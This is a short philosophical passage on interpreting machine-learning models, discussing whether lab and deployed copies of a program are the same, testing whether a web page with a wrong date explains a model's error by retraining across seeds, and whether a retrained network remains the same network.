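Experiments can't settle whether a program is an abstract object, but a developer can test whether the answer matters in a particular case. If she has two copies of a program, she could run the same 10,000 prompts and patches on the laboratory's version and on the version that serves users. If the outputs always match, she can apply her findings to either version with confidence. If 200 differ, she has to say which version she is explaining and check whether rounding or hardware is responsible.

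A researcher could retrain the model without the web page that has the wrong date, first with the original seed and then with twenty others, and compare each result with a model trained on all the data with the same seed. If removing the page improves the model's answer by a similar amount every time, the page explains both this model's mistake and the training procedure's tendency to produce it. If the answer improves with the other seeds but not with the original one, the page explains only the tendency. Few laboratories could afford to do this for the full training of a large language model, but it is feasible for small models or for a short final round of training.

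It remains unclear whether a network retrained from the same starting weights is still the same network. With more water, our plant would have grown different leaves but still have been the same plant. Anyone who says that different final weights make it a different network would need to explain why the plant case is different.
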